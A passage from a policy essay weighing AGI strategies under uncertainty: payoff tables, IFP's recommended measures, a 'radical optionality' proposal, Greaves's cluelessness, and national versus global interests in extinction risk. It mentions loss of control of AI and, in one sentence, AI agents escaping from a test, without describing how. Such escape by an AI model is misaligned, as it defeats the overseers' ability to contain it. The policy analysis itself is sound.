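| AGI Rideout | Protect data centres and reduce the risk of war while research continues | Takeoff lasts only months, or the greatest danger is losing control of the AI |
| Plan A | Seek a joint pause with China | The danger is small, or China could keep training in secret |

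Frelinger and Mueller expect a long, uneven transition and think governments have little influence over its pace. If governments could slow AI down, following Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would mean accepting dangers that people could have reduced. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed doesn't rule out a long transition, but it makes relying on one riskier.

Jackson's argument works best for accidents that a country can recover from. If the faster route also carried a 1 per cent yearly chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of such a disaster within 30 years would be 26 per cent, and comparing growth rates would miss the main danger.

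### Policies that help in both worlds

IFP recommends 23 measures that are meant to be worthwhile even if AI never automates its own research. They must target serious and irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI or putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. They should also not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Several measures clearly fit the third row of the payoff table. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the US government. It also recommends a project to build a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify, and more spending on cybersecurity, which would protect hospitals from ordinary criminals even if AI progress stopped.

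Other measures could cause more regret. IFP would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend America's lead, so that the country has more time to manage the risks. If China is not racing, such controls might persuade it to start. They could also damage the US-Chinese dialogue in which IFP wants the two governments to write joint safety guidelines.

The usefulness of the whole package depends on when AI research is automated. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. On that timeline, verification technology that takes four years to develop would be ready. If the company leaders who expect full automation by 2028 are right, the technology would come too late, and governments should start with measures that work within months, such as reporting requirements.

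Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI want governments to spend far more on keeping their options open. Clark describes their proposal, *radical optionality*, in *Import AI 456*. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the expertise, legal powers and sources of information they might need in a crisis. Companies would have to report on their systems, auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who reveal dangers. Some rules would take effect only if AI reached a specified level.

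IFP looks for measures with low costs, whereas this proposal treats cost as a minor concern. With the original scores, subtracting another 10 points for cost was enough to make the option a poor choice. But if waiting in the fast world scores −900, the option with this deduction has the highest expected score when p is between about 1.6 and 20 per cent. The proposal is therefore much more attractive to people who think a fast takeoff would be catastrophic without preparation.

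A government might also abuse the new powers. The researchers reply that powers to gather information are not easily abused. They advise against massively expanding emergency powers and suggest that governments use only AI systems that follow the law. Clark, who supports the proposal, is less confident, because a determined government can stretch a power far beyond what its drafters imagined. If the greatest danger is an AI-enabled coup by the government itself, even modest new powers need strong courts and independent oversight.

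### Effects that nobody can foresee

A policy that looks good in both worlds may still have effects centuries later that make it bad overall. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two forms of this problem. She calls the first *simple cluelessness*. For example, holding a door for a stranger slightly changes the timing of her day, and perhaps eventually which children people conceive. But you have no more reason to expect these effects to make history worse than better, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. In *complex cluelessness*, there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them.

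Chip controls are an example of the complex kind. They might give careful developers more time, or they might provoke a reckless race. Suppose they would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points in the first case and lower it by the same amount in the second. Counting only people alive today, the controls would save 160,000 lives on average if the chance of the first case is 51 per cent, and lose as many if it is 49 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. If all we can say is that it lies between 30 and 70 per cent, the expected effect could be anything from 3.2 million lives lost to 3.2 million saved.

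One response is to use our best guess anyway, since refusing to choose is also a choice. This is consistent, but it makes an important decision depend on an estimate that the same person might have put slightly lower the day before. Another response is to ignore the distant effects and decide based on the ones we can foresee. That makes sense for everyday decisions like holding a door open, but with chip controls we would be ignoring effects that we have specific reasons to expect.

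Officials who are uncertain about the distant future can still look for policies where the reasons on one side are much stronger. For example, fixing a flaw that lets AI agents escape from a test could conceivably do harm, perhaps by making a company overconfident, but it is much easier to argue that the fix would help. That gives officials a reason to prefer some policies to others, even though the distant future remains uncertain.

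People can also leave more of the decision to later generations, who may know more. This is a reason to build the ability to act, but it assumes that later decision-makers will use that ability well. A future government could have worse intentions even if it is better informed.

### Whose interests count

Suppose a faster American AI programme would save two million American lives through better medicine, but raise the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That added risk amounts to about eight million expected deaths worldwide, about 340,000 of them American. A president would approve the programme if they counted only American lives, but not if they counted everyone's equally.

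In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) analyses this conflict using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between two kinds of reason. An *agent-neutral* reason, such as the reason to reduce suffering, applies to everyone. An *agent-relative* reason, such as a president's duty to protect American citizens, depends on who someone is. Nagel thought that both kinds of reason are legitimate and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them.

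Cibralic treats catastrophic and irreversible risks as limits on which strategies are permissible, and allows leaders to favour their own citizens only when choosing among the strategies that remain. If a 0.1-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction is over the limit, the president would have to reject the programme even if it saved twenty million Americans. If risks and national benefits were instead combined in a single sum, a large enough benefit could justify imposing almost any risk on the rest of the world.

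It is hard to decide where to set the limit and what to do if every option exceeds it. Suppose racing carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, but holding back carries a 6 per cent risk because a careless rival would then finish first. A limit below 5 per cent rules out both, so the president has to compare the risks after all. Leaders in both countries could then describe their own programme as the safer one, and independent estimates of the risks would matter a great deal.

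The conflict may be smaller in practice than it looks. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity will get the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful agency and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. An arrangement that makes war less likely protects Americans and everyone else. The hardest cases arise when a country believes it could gain lasting control over the others, because its leaders would then have the most to gain from taking a risk that the whole world shares.
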